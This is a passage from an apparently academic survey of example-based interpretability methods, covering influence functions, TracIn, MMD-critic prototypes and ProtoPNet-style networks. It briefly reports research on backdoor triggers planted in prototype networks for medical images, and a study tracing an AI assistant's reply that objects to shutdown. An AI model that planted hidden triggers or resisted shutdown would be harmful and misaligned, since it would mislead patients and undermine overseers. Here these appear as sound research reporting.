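*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the accuracy of influence estimates depends heavily on the network. For a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the estimates' correlation with the results of retraining was 0.97 if training penalised large weights and 0.51 if it did not. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse. Accuracy also varied between test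 examples. On ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, even retraining gave noisy results.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, attribute most of the mismatch between influence functions and retraining to how the two are compared. Retraining usually starts from new random weights, whereas influence functions describe small movements from the existing ones. Practical versions of influence functions also add a term to make the Hessian invertible, which keeps the weights close to their original values. If the original network had not finished training, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. Errors from the linear approximation and from inverting the Hessian were at least ten times smaller in most networks.

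Bae and colleagues found that influence functions closely match the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's other predictions much as they were, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch without it. For an existing network, the first effect may even be the better one to ask about. But knowing it does not justify telling a patient that the diagnosis would have been different if a certain scan had been missing from the training data.

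### Following the training steps with TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by following what happened during training. When the network trains on example z with step size η, its weights move by −η∇L(z). The loss on a test example then falls by about

η ∇L(z_test) · ∇L(z).

If η is 0.1 and the two gradients are (1, 2) and (2, 1), the dot product is 4 and the test loss falls by about 0.4. Their method, TracIn, adds up these amounts over every step that used z. Recalculating every step would be too slow, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

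TracIn(z, z_test) = Σ_i η_i ∇L(z_test, θ_i) · ∇L(z, θ_i),

where θ_i are the weights at checkpoint i. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix in the influence formula also leaves a dot product of gradients, so gradient similarity can approximate influence with little computation. However, TracIn divides the improvement that occurred during training among the examples, while influence functions estimate what would happen without an example. Garima and colleagues point out that this difference matters when the training data contain near-copies. Deleting one of two almost identical scans may change nothing even if the pair was important, but TracIn gives credit to both.

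On MNIST, the estimated change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. Garima and colleagues also gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and another method. This makes TracIn useful for cleaning data, but an image's influence on itself is weak evidence of which images explain the prediction for a different image.

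### Do influential texts resemble a language model's output?

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top texts shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme. One was a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a human crew to stay, and another was about a man trying to survive in a desert.

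Influence was spread over many texts, so a handful of examples would not account for a typical output. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data, and they acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertain convergence and the definition of influence itself, because a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

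Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked in *Under the Influence* whether the influential texts contain what a model needed to learn. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong, and ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a query than an incorrect one.

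For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%. For facts that link two names, such as a country and its capital, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both names. Simple gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods tested.

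Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn the reflexive. When a model had learned facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and the model may have learned from these which answers are common. An influential example can therefore affect the model without looking like a reason to a reader. The results for facts are less certain, because removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points and left few facts to study.

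Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, removed some of this uncertainty by training a language model on made-up facts, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each fact from. Similarity between final-layer representations was a poor way to find these documents in every setting. In one task, EK-FAC found 70% of them when each fact appeared in one document but only 45% when it appeared in 50. A keyword search that did not use the model did well throughout, because the questions and documents shared distinctive words.

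Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If a model gives the correct next word a probability p, then

∇L = (1 − p) ∇L_odds, where L_odds = −log(p / (1 − p)).

At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the gradient of L_odds. A model that has learned a fact well confidently predicts the words that state it, so those words contribute little to the usual gradient. Averaging over a whole document shrinks their contribution further. Switching to L_odds and scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens increased the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

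They then tested the L_odds change by retraining on a separate set of facts. Accuracy fell by up to 30% when they removed the documents that standard EK-FAC ranked highest, and by 46% with both changes. For the dot product of gradients, the reduction rose from 7% to 23%. These are averages over eight retraining runs, so they are much stronger evidence of a causal role than Yadav and Chaudhuri's removals. However, they measure the effect of removing many documents together, so they do not show that any one document was responsible for an answer.

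Searching representations takes much less computation than calculating gradients, but the two can rank examples very differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. Rankings by gradients had almost no correlation with rankings by text embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. When one method used the model's internal states and the other used gradients, the predictions were right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers did not retrain the models, so they cannot tell which rankings are more accurate, but they advise against substituting one kind of method for another.

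## Prototypes and criticisms: the methods of Been Kim and colleagues

Nearest cases and influential examples both explain a single prediction. Prototypes give people an idea of a whole cluster or dataset through a few examples that represent it. Been Kim developed two methods for choosing prototypes, each with different co-authors. The Bayesian Case Model also identifies the features that define each cluster. MMD-critic adds criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Neither method needs a neural network, but MMD-critic can use a network's activations as easily as pixels.

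### The Bayesian Case Model

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014) describes a statistical model that sorts data into clusters without labels. Each cluster has a prototype, which is a real example from the data, and a set of important features. The features matter because a good example need not resemble a case in every way. For example, someone who shares a viewer's taste in horror films can help that viewer find good ones even if they disagree about cartoons.

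The model assumes that the data arose through the following generative process:

1. For each cluster, pick one of the examples at random as the prototype.
2. Mark each feature as important to the cluster with probability q.
3. For each feature, draw a list of probabilities for its possible values, favouring the prototype's value if the feature is important.
4. For each example, draw weights that determine how much it takes from each cluster.
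5. For each feature of that example, pick a cluster according to the weights, then draw the feature's value from that cluster's probabilities.

Step 5 picks a cluster separately for each feature, so one example can combine parts of several prototypes.

A copying function g controls step 3. For cluster s and feature j, let p_sj be the prototype's value, and let ω_sj be 1 if the feature is important and 0 if it is not. For each possible value v,

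g(v) = λ(1 + c) if ω_sj = 1 and v = p_sj, and g(v) = λ otherwise.

The probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of probabilities. The average probability of the value v is g(v) divided by the sum of g over all values. Suppose the feature is colour, the prototype is green, and the other options are red and blue. Take λ = 1 and c = 50, which Kim, Rudin and Shah used for a set of cartoon faces. If colour is important, g is 51 for green and 1 for each of the others, so green has an average probability of 51/53, or about 96%. If colour is unimportant, each of the three has an average probability of a third.

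In practice, the examples are known and the clusters, prototypes and important features are not. Gibbs sampling starts with a random guess at all of these and then redraws each one in turn, given the current values of the rest. The weights and probabilities from steps 3 and 4 drop out of the calculation, which leaves only counts. The sampler assigns feature j of an example, with value v, to cluster s with a probability proportional to

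(α/S + a) × (g(v) + b) / (G + t).

Here S is the number of clusters, α is a setting, and G is the sum of g over all values. The count a is how many of the example's other features are in cluster s. The count t is how many other examples have feature j in cluster s, and b is how many of those have the value v.

Suppose there are two clusters, α is 1, and the sampler is redrawing the cluster for a face's green colour. Colour is important in cluster 1, whose prototype is green, and unimportant in cluster 2. Three of the face's other features are assigned to cluster 1 and one to cluster 2. Each cluster also has the colours of ten other faces assigned to it, and nine of these are green in cluster 1 and two in cluster 2. The formula gives 3.5 × 60/63 ≈ 3.33 for cluster 1 and 1.5 × 3/13 ≈ 0.35 for cluster 2, so the sampler picks cluster 1 about 91% of the time.

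The sampler redraws the important features and the prototypes in a similar way. A feature is likely to become important if most of the cluster's values for it match the prototype's. On handwritten digits, the important features included blank areas. Empty pixels on the left helped to define a 7, because a 9 would have part of its loop there.

The Bayesian Case Model finds clusters in data and explains them. It is not a method for explaining neural networks, and its clusters may be unrelated to how a network groups the same examples. Its standard form also requires features with a limited number of possible values, whereas a network's activations vary continuously.

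### The recipe experiment

Kim, Rudin and Shah tested whether the prototypes helped people understand clusters of recipes. They compared their model with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model that describes each cluster by the probabilities of different ingredients. Each of 24 participants saw the ingredients of 16 recipes, without names or instructions, and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For half of the recipes, participants saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype, and for the other half they saw the same number of top ingredients from each LDA topic. Half of the participants started with the prototypes and half with the topics.

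Participants gave 384 answers. They were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with LDA, a statistically significant difference. They took about 32 seconds per question with either format. In questionnaires, they showed no significant preference, and the researchers concluded that participants had not noticed how much better they did with prototypes. People's opinions of an explanation can therefore be poor evidence of how much it helps them.

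The comparison is fairly careful, since both models assigned every test recipe to the cluster that two people had independently judged correct. But participants did not see which ingredients the Bayesian Case Model had marked as important, so the experiment tested only the prototypes. The prototypes may have worked better because the ingredients of a real recipe belong together, while a topic's top ingredients may come from many different dishes.

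### How MMD-critic chooses prototypes

Prototypes can be misleading because people tend to over-generalise from typical examples. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) therefore proposed showing unusual examples as well. Its method, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes whose distribution matches that of the data as closely as possible, then identifies where the two distributions still differ.

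It measures closeness with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²),

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of points by comparing the average value of a function over each set. It is the largest difference that any function in a certain class can produce, and the kernel determines the class. For data X and prototypes S, its square is

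MMD² = (average k within X) − 2 × (average k between X and S) + (average k within S).

The first term does not depend on the prototypes, so making MMD² as small as possible is the same as making

J(S) = 2 × (average k between X and S) − (average k within S)

as large as possible. The first part of J measures relevance and is high when the prototypes are close to many data points. The second part measures redundancy and is high when the prototypes are close to each other.

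Trying every possible set of prototypes would take too long, so MMD-critic uses a greedy search. It starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the data point that gives the highest J.

In a small example with γ = 1, six points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 12. Points at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.37, points at a distance of 2 have 0.02, and points farther apart have almost none. The point at 1 is the most similar to the rest of the data overall, so it becomes the first prototype. Adding 0 as the second would give slightly higher relevance than adding 6 (0.520 compared with 0.517), but also higher redundancy (0.684 compared with 0.5), because 0 is close to 1. J is therefore −0.16 for the pair 1 and 0, and 0.02 for the pair 1 and 6. The points at 6 and 7 are equally good choices for the second prototype, and the search might take 6.

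Greedy search has a well-known guarantee for scores that start at zero, never fall when a point is added, and have diminishing returns. It reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Szabó (2017), in slides on the paper, sets out the conditions under which J is supposed to qualify. One is that the similarity between any two different points is at most

1 / (n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3),

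if every point has a similarity of 1 to itself. For six points the limit is 1/273, which the example far exceeds. For 1,000 images it is about one in a billion. A kernel that narrow treats all images as almost completely unrelated, so every set of the same size gets nearly the same J, and the guarantee says little about which images to choose.

The guarantee also fails at the first step. J is defined as 0 for an empty set, but in the example it falls to −0.42 when the search adds the first point. With an extremely narrow kernel, it falls to about 2/n − 1. The search can still work well in practice, and in the example it finds a pair with the highest J.

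### Finding criticisms with the witness function

The function that produces the largest difference in the definition of MMD is called the witness function. Up to scaling, its value at a point x is

f(x) = (average k between x and the data) − (average k between x and the prototypes).

A positive value of the witness function means the prototypes under-represent the area around x, and a negative value means they over-represent it. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, had used the function to find where a statistical model misrepresents its training data. MMD-critic applies the same idea to a set of prototypes.

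In the example, with prototypes at 1 and 6, the witness function is about 0.05 at 0 and 2, and 0.04 at 7. It is 0.17 at 12, because no prototype is nearby, so 12 becomes the first criticism.

If MMD-critic chose criticisms by the witness function alone, it might show several copies of the same odd image. It therefore chooses the set C that maximises

Σ |f(x)| + log det K_C,

where the sum runs over the criticisms in C and K_C is the table of their similarities to each other. For two criticisms with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k². The second term is then close to 0 if the two are very different, but about −3.9 if their similarity is 0.99. Since |f| cannot exceed 1, no pair of witness values could make up for such a penalty.

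Whether a point is a prototype or a criticism depends partly on how many prototypes the user asks for. In the example, 12 is the criticism when there are two prototypes, but if the search continues for one more step, it picks 12 as the third prototype.

### Tests on digits and dogs

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo first tested the prototypes on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, using a Gaussian kernel on the pixels. They gave each test image the label of its most similar prototype. MMD-critic did as well as or better than k-medoids, which chooses central examples from clusters, and the method from Bien and Tibshirani's *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012). It did particularly well with few prototypes, which is useful for a summary that people have to read. The test did not use the criticisms.

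*MARGIN* (2017) tested criticisms by training classifiers on them, assuming that unusual examples should be the least helpful for learning the general pattern. A classifier trained on MARGIN's criticisms made considerably more errors than one trained on MMD-critic's, so MARGIN's criticisms were better by this measure. However, unusual images score well on this test whether or not they help people understand the data.

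For a test with human participants, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo used ImageNet photographs of animals. They represented each photograph by 2,048 activations from a trained image classifier and ran MMD-critic on these vectors. For two breeds of dog, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

In the pilot study, each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph to assign to one of them. Four men each answered 18 questions after three practice questions. The groups appeared in four forms: prototypes only, prototypes with criticisms, randomly chosen examples, or all the images (100 per species). The first three forms contained the same number of images.

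| Images shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random examples | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Participants did better with chosen examples than with random ones or with the full collection. Adding criticisms seemed to raise accuracy further, although participants also took longer. One participant said that the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the prototypes.

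With four participants, these figures are only suggestive. The standard deviations ranged from 20 to 41 percentage points, so the 12.5-point advantage of adding criticisms could easily be due to chance. The number of participants is also slightly uncertain, since a chart in the researchers' slides lists three.

The study also did not test prototypes shown together with a few randomly chosen images. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, pointed out that participants might have done just as well with random criticisms. The condition with only random examples does not settle this, because it had no prototypes. Another reviewer thought that choosing criticisms looked like detecting outliers, and objected that the paper did not compare MMD-critic with any existing outlier detection method. The researchers' slides list such a comparison, using human participants,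 as future work.

The pilot study also shows little about the network that supplied the activations. Participants had to identify the animal's true group, not predict the network's answer. In reading-group slides that reproduce the paper's results, Jitkrittum (2017) asked how much the activations had contributed. The study provides no way to tell, because no participant saw prototypes chosen using pixels instead of activations.

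### Running MMD-critic on a network's activations

To apply MMD-critic to a network, one replaces each input in the kernel with its representation:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖h(x) − h(y)‖²).

The method works the same way when it compares inputs by the network's representations instead of their pixels. It selects prototypes from regions where the network places many inputs close together, and criticisms from regions that the prototypes cover badly. A photograph of a dog in a costume may become a criticism because the network represents it differently from other photographs of the breed. Prototypes chosen by comparing the pixels of the same photographs could be quite different.

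This gives an overview of how the network groups its inputs, much like a t-SNE map, but it compares the representations in all their dimensions and shows actual examples. The network's predictions for the prototypes and criticisms can also reveal a kind of input that it handles badly. *TraNCE* (2025) uses MMD-critic more narrowly, to find training images that illustrate individual concepts in a convolutional network. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) chooses examples from the representations of two differently designed image classifiers, to compare which examples are typical in each network's representations.

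Prototypes chosen this way do not explain a particular prediction. Like nearest cases found from raw activations, they can depend on activations that hardly affect the class scores. Running MMD-critic on contributions to a class score would avoid this problem, although the prototypes would be specific to that class. Other researchers have built prototypes into the network, which uses them to make predictions.

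### How the kernel changes the examples

The choice of γ can change which examples are selected as criticisms. In the example with six points, lowering γ from 1 to 0.01 makes even distant points fairly similar. The search still chooses 1 and 6 as prototypes, although in the opposite order, but the criticism moves from 12 to 2, which is next to a prototype. The witness function is −0.096 at 2 and 0.065 at 12, so the prototypes over-represent the area around 2 more than they under-represent the isolated point at 12. A viewer who expects criticisms to be outliers would misunderstand this one.

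With activations, the right γ depends on the typical distance between representations. If γ is too large, all inputs seem unrelated, and if it is too small, they all seem alike. When the prototypes serve as a classifier, one can choose the γ that gives the fewest errors, but there is no such test when they serve as a summary for people to look at. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo left the effect of the kernel for future work. *Adaptive Latent-Space Constraints in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025), which uses MMD to compare networks' representations, calls the measure "highly sensitive to the choice of kernel". One alternative is to learn the kernel from data. *MiniMMD* (2026) cites growing evidence that kernels work well with features learned by neural networks, but describes how best to adapt those features as an open question.

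*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) extends MMD-critic by giving each prototype a weight that shows how much of the data it represents. In the example with γ = 1, the prototype at 1 would get about 56% of the total weight and the one at 6 about 44%, because 1 has more points around it. ProtoDash's guarantee for its greedy search also covers a much wider range of kernels than MMD-critic's, but users still have to choose the kernel.

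ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used this to summarise sets of handwritten digits with different proportions of each digit. When the set contained only one digit, almost all the prototypes ProtoDash chose were images of that digit. This is right for a summary, but it means that changing the data can change the prototypes even if the network stays the same. If a collection contains mostly indoor photographs of a breed, most of its prototypes will probably be indoor photographs too, whether or not the network uses the background to recognise the breed.

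### When the dataset creates the pattern

People often describe what a single neuron responds to by looking at the examples that activate it most. These examples serve much like prototypes and can mislead in a similar way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that represents each sentence by 768 activations in its final layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that activated a neuron most strongly.

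For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Each set suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings had little in common. On average, the researchers found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

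They also compared neurons with random directions, which are randomly weighted combinations of all the activations. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those made up of random sentences. A clear theme among a neuron's top examples is poor evidence that the neuron has a special meaning, because random directions produce such themes about as often.

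Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way the model arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the representation space, and sentences that are close together tend to have similar content. The sentences farthest along almost any direction may therefore be near each other and share a theme. Some sentences are also extreme in many directions. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the places among the top examples, though the illusion persisted after the researchers removed them. The people judging the sentences also contributed to the illusion, since some saw patterns much more readily than others.

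Some directions do have a consistent relationship to certain words. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by how strongly the sentences activated a neuron, and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. In a single dataset, this would happen by chance for about 1.7% of neuron-word pairs, but it happened for 23% to 30%. For 1.9% of pairs it happened in all four datasets, which would be extremely rare by chance. Finding these relationships required the whole range of activations and several datasets.

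The same precautions make sense for prototypes chosen from activations. If the prototypes from two collections of images suggest the same grouping, that grouping is less likely to be a quirk of one collection. A comparison with an untrained network is also useful.

Using a more varied dataset helps, but does not remove the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from The Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be misleading if its strongest activations occurred only in one kind of text. Random baselines are also important. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to sparse autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting values. On several standard evaluations,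 these autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

Researchers now often look beyond the strongest examples. To describe a sparse autoencoder's features, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a language model up to ten of the examples that activate each feature most strongly, plus five from each quarter of the feature's range of non-zero activations. A different model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. The harder tests include texts in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active.

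These near misses partly serve as criticisms, because they show where a description stops being true. *DECODE* (2026) gives an example from a study in which experts examined features. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". One expert found that the first feature seemed to cover every such word except "state". The descriptions of the individual features were accurate, but the expert noticed this exception only when reading the two sets of examples side by side.

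## Networks that classify by comparison with learned prototypes

A prototype network calculates its class scores by comparing the input with prototypes, so each prototype can affect the prediction, unlike those chosen by MMD-critic. Dodge's objection that similar cases imply a decision method the model does not use is therefore much weaker for these networks.

The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. One of them, Cynthia Rudin, had also worked on the Bayesian Case Model. ProtoPNet compares parts of images, so its explanation for a classification might be that a bird's head resembles the head in one training photograph and its wing resembles the wing in another.

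### How ProtoPNet calculates a class score

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each of which roughly corresponds to one area of the image.
2. For each prototype, which is a vector of the same length, ProtoPNet calculates the squared distance d² to all 49 vectors in the grid.
3. It converts each squared distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, and keeps the highest of the 49.
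4. For each class, it multiplies the similarities by that class's weights and adds up the results.

The similarity is highest when the distance is zero, and falls towards zero as the distance grows. Suppose ε is 0.0001 and the score for "woodpecker" depends on three prototypes:

| Prototype | d² | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 | 4.6 |
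| Woodpecker wing | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Sparrow head | 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 |

The class score is 6.65. Without the first prototype it would be 2.05, and another class might score higher. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, while the weights stay at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. This stage penalises wrong answers. It also pushes at least one vector from each training image towards a prototype of the image's own class, and all the image's vectors away from the prototypes of other classes.

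At this point a prototype is only a vector of numbers and may not match any real image. The second stage, called projection, replaces it with the closest vector from any training image of the same class. The prototype is then the network's representation of one part of a real image, and ProtoPNet can show that part to the user.

Projection moves the prototypes, so it can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the guarantee requires a gap of at least 13.9, so it may not cover many predictions. The third stage adjusts only the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is a woodpecker because it does not look like a sparrow".

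Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. They compared it with ordinary classifiers built on the same convolutional networks and trained on the same cropped photographs.

| Convolutional network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
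| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Using prototypes therefore lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but users would have three times as many prototypes to look at.

Many later designs keep the basic idea. According to the survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), ProtoPShare lets classes share prototypes, Deformable ProtoPNet lets the relative positions of the parts vary with the input, and ProtoTree arranges the comparisons in a decision tree.

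### When similar patches do not look similar

A high similarity score means that two vectors are close together. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether it also means that two patches look alike to a person. They took bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and altered them too slightly for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, ProtoPNet had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. After the alteration, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach with a higher similarity score, and still predicted the right species.

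They then tried this on 200 photographs for each of two networks. They counted an attempt as successful if at least one of the five most similar prototypes matched a new place better than its original one. The success rate was 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such alterations lowered the rates to 34% and 27%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

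Alterations like these do not happen by accident, and ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to them too. The second experiment is more relevant to everyday use. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the images came from different sources, and trained new ProtoPNets. Accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test photographs were compressed in the same pattern, but only 45% to 50% when none had extra compression. If accuracy on the other 100 species did not change, the networks recognised fewer than one in five photographs of the species they had learned from compressed images.

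The networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the species, but their explanations still showed matching parts of birds. Compressing randomly chosen training images largely removed the loss of accuracy and made the similarities more stable, but this remedy requires someone to know about the compression. A difference between hospitals' scanners could affect a medical network in the same way and would be harder to notice in the explanations.

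### Evidence from outside the highlighted patch

ProtoPNet shows where a prototype matches by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and drawing a box around the highest values. This assumes that the vector at each grid position describes only the corresponding part of the photograph, but in a deep convolutional network each vector can depend on the whole image.

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested the highlighted areas by deleting up to 2% of the image, starting with the pixels marked as most important, and measuring how much of the similarity remained. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, an average of 98% remained with ProtoTree's own highlighting and 77% with PRP, a method that traces the similarity back through the network's layers. PRP was therefore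 better at finding the pixels that mattered. The difference was smaller for ProtoPNet (39% and 31%), possibly because its photographs were cropped closely around the birds.

Inaccurate highlighting can make a sound network look biased. ProtoTree's own highlighting made 35.4% of its prototypes seem to show background instead of a bird, compared with only 0.5% under PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's highlighting hid a real bias.

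Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, altered only the pixels outside the highlighted box, aiming to reduce the image's similarity to its best-matching prototype as much as possible. For ProtoPNet, that similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy on birds fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. Because the changes were deliberately harmful, these results do not measure how much the surroundings normally contribute.

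Sacha and colleagues reduced the problem by hiding random areas of the training images and penalising the network when hiding everything outside the box changed its similarities. Together, these changes cut the fall in similarity to 1.7%. Hiding random areas alone cut it to 5.0% and raised ordinary accuracy to 78.6%.

The problem may be worse in vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and mix information between all of them at every layer. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much transformer-based prototype networks depend on this mixing. They passed each region used in an explanation through the network without the rest of the image. They also retrained the last layers under this restriction, since a network may fail on isolated regions only because it was never trained on any.

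| Transformer version of | Normal accuracy on birds | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |

Even after retraining, accuracy was 29 to 67 percentage points below normal, so a substantial part of normal accuracy depended on information from outside the regions shown. Region size also affected accuracy, with ProtoViT reaching 44.8% when the regions were larger.

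In another test, Tomczyk and colleagues painted over each region with a uniform colour. More than 80% of the evidence that had been credited to the regions in the three networks remained. The researchers attribute this remaining evidence to the rest of the image, but that may not be the whole explanation. ProtoViT's evidence changed by only about 10% when they removed everything except the region, which would be surprising if most of it came from elsewhere. Its prototypes may have a fairly high similarity to almost any input.

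### Car prototypes in a bird classifier

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of a trained bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. The classifier was ProtoViT, in which a prototype can consist of up to four small patches. They swapped each prototype for the car patch with the most similar representation, then fine-tuned the network.

Accuracy on birds fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% in the best version, and from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest. One explanation matched a bird's eye to a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Some matches, such as blue feathers with blue paintwork, had an obvious basis, but others made no sense to a person.

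Geometry helps explain this result. A position can be worked out from its distances to enough fixed points, whatever those points are. Similarities to 2,000 car patches can therefore preserve much of the information in a bird's representation, and the final layer can learn to use it. This means that high accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. A viewer would notice if a prototype showed a whole car, but might mistake a small patch of dark metal for a wing.

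Baniecki and Biecek also planted hidden triggers in PIP-Net, another prototype network, which they had trained to detect malignant skin lesions and abnormal bone X-rays. They added a small pattern to the corner of training images, reversed the labels of those images, and trained the network to give the same explanation with the pattern as without it. In the most vulnerable version of PIP-Net, the pattern changed 91.0% of the predictions on skin images. Accuracy on images without the pattern barely fell, from 87.6% to 87.5%.

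In examples where the attack succeeded, the explanation did not highlight the pattern. Looking through all the prototypes would not reveal the attack either, because the images used to display them do not contain the pattern. The attacker needs control over training, so the attack is mainly a danger when someone uses a network from an untrusted source. Still, the attack shows that a prototype network can give a plausible explanation while something else determines its prediction.

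Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". Chen and colleagues, however, call ProtoPNet interpretable because the comparisons it shows are used in its calculation. The experiments with birds and cars do not refute this, but they show that a comparison can be used in the calculation and still mean little to a person.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

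Tomczyk and colleagues built IsoPartFormer to prevent information from leaking between regions. It divides the object into six parts without using part labels, and passes each part through the network alone. Separate terms cover pairs of parts. A part's contribution to a class score is

s w (cos(f, P) − 1),

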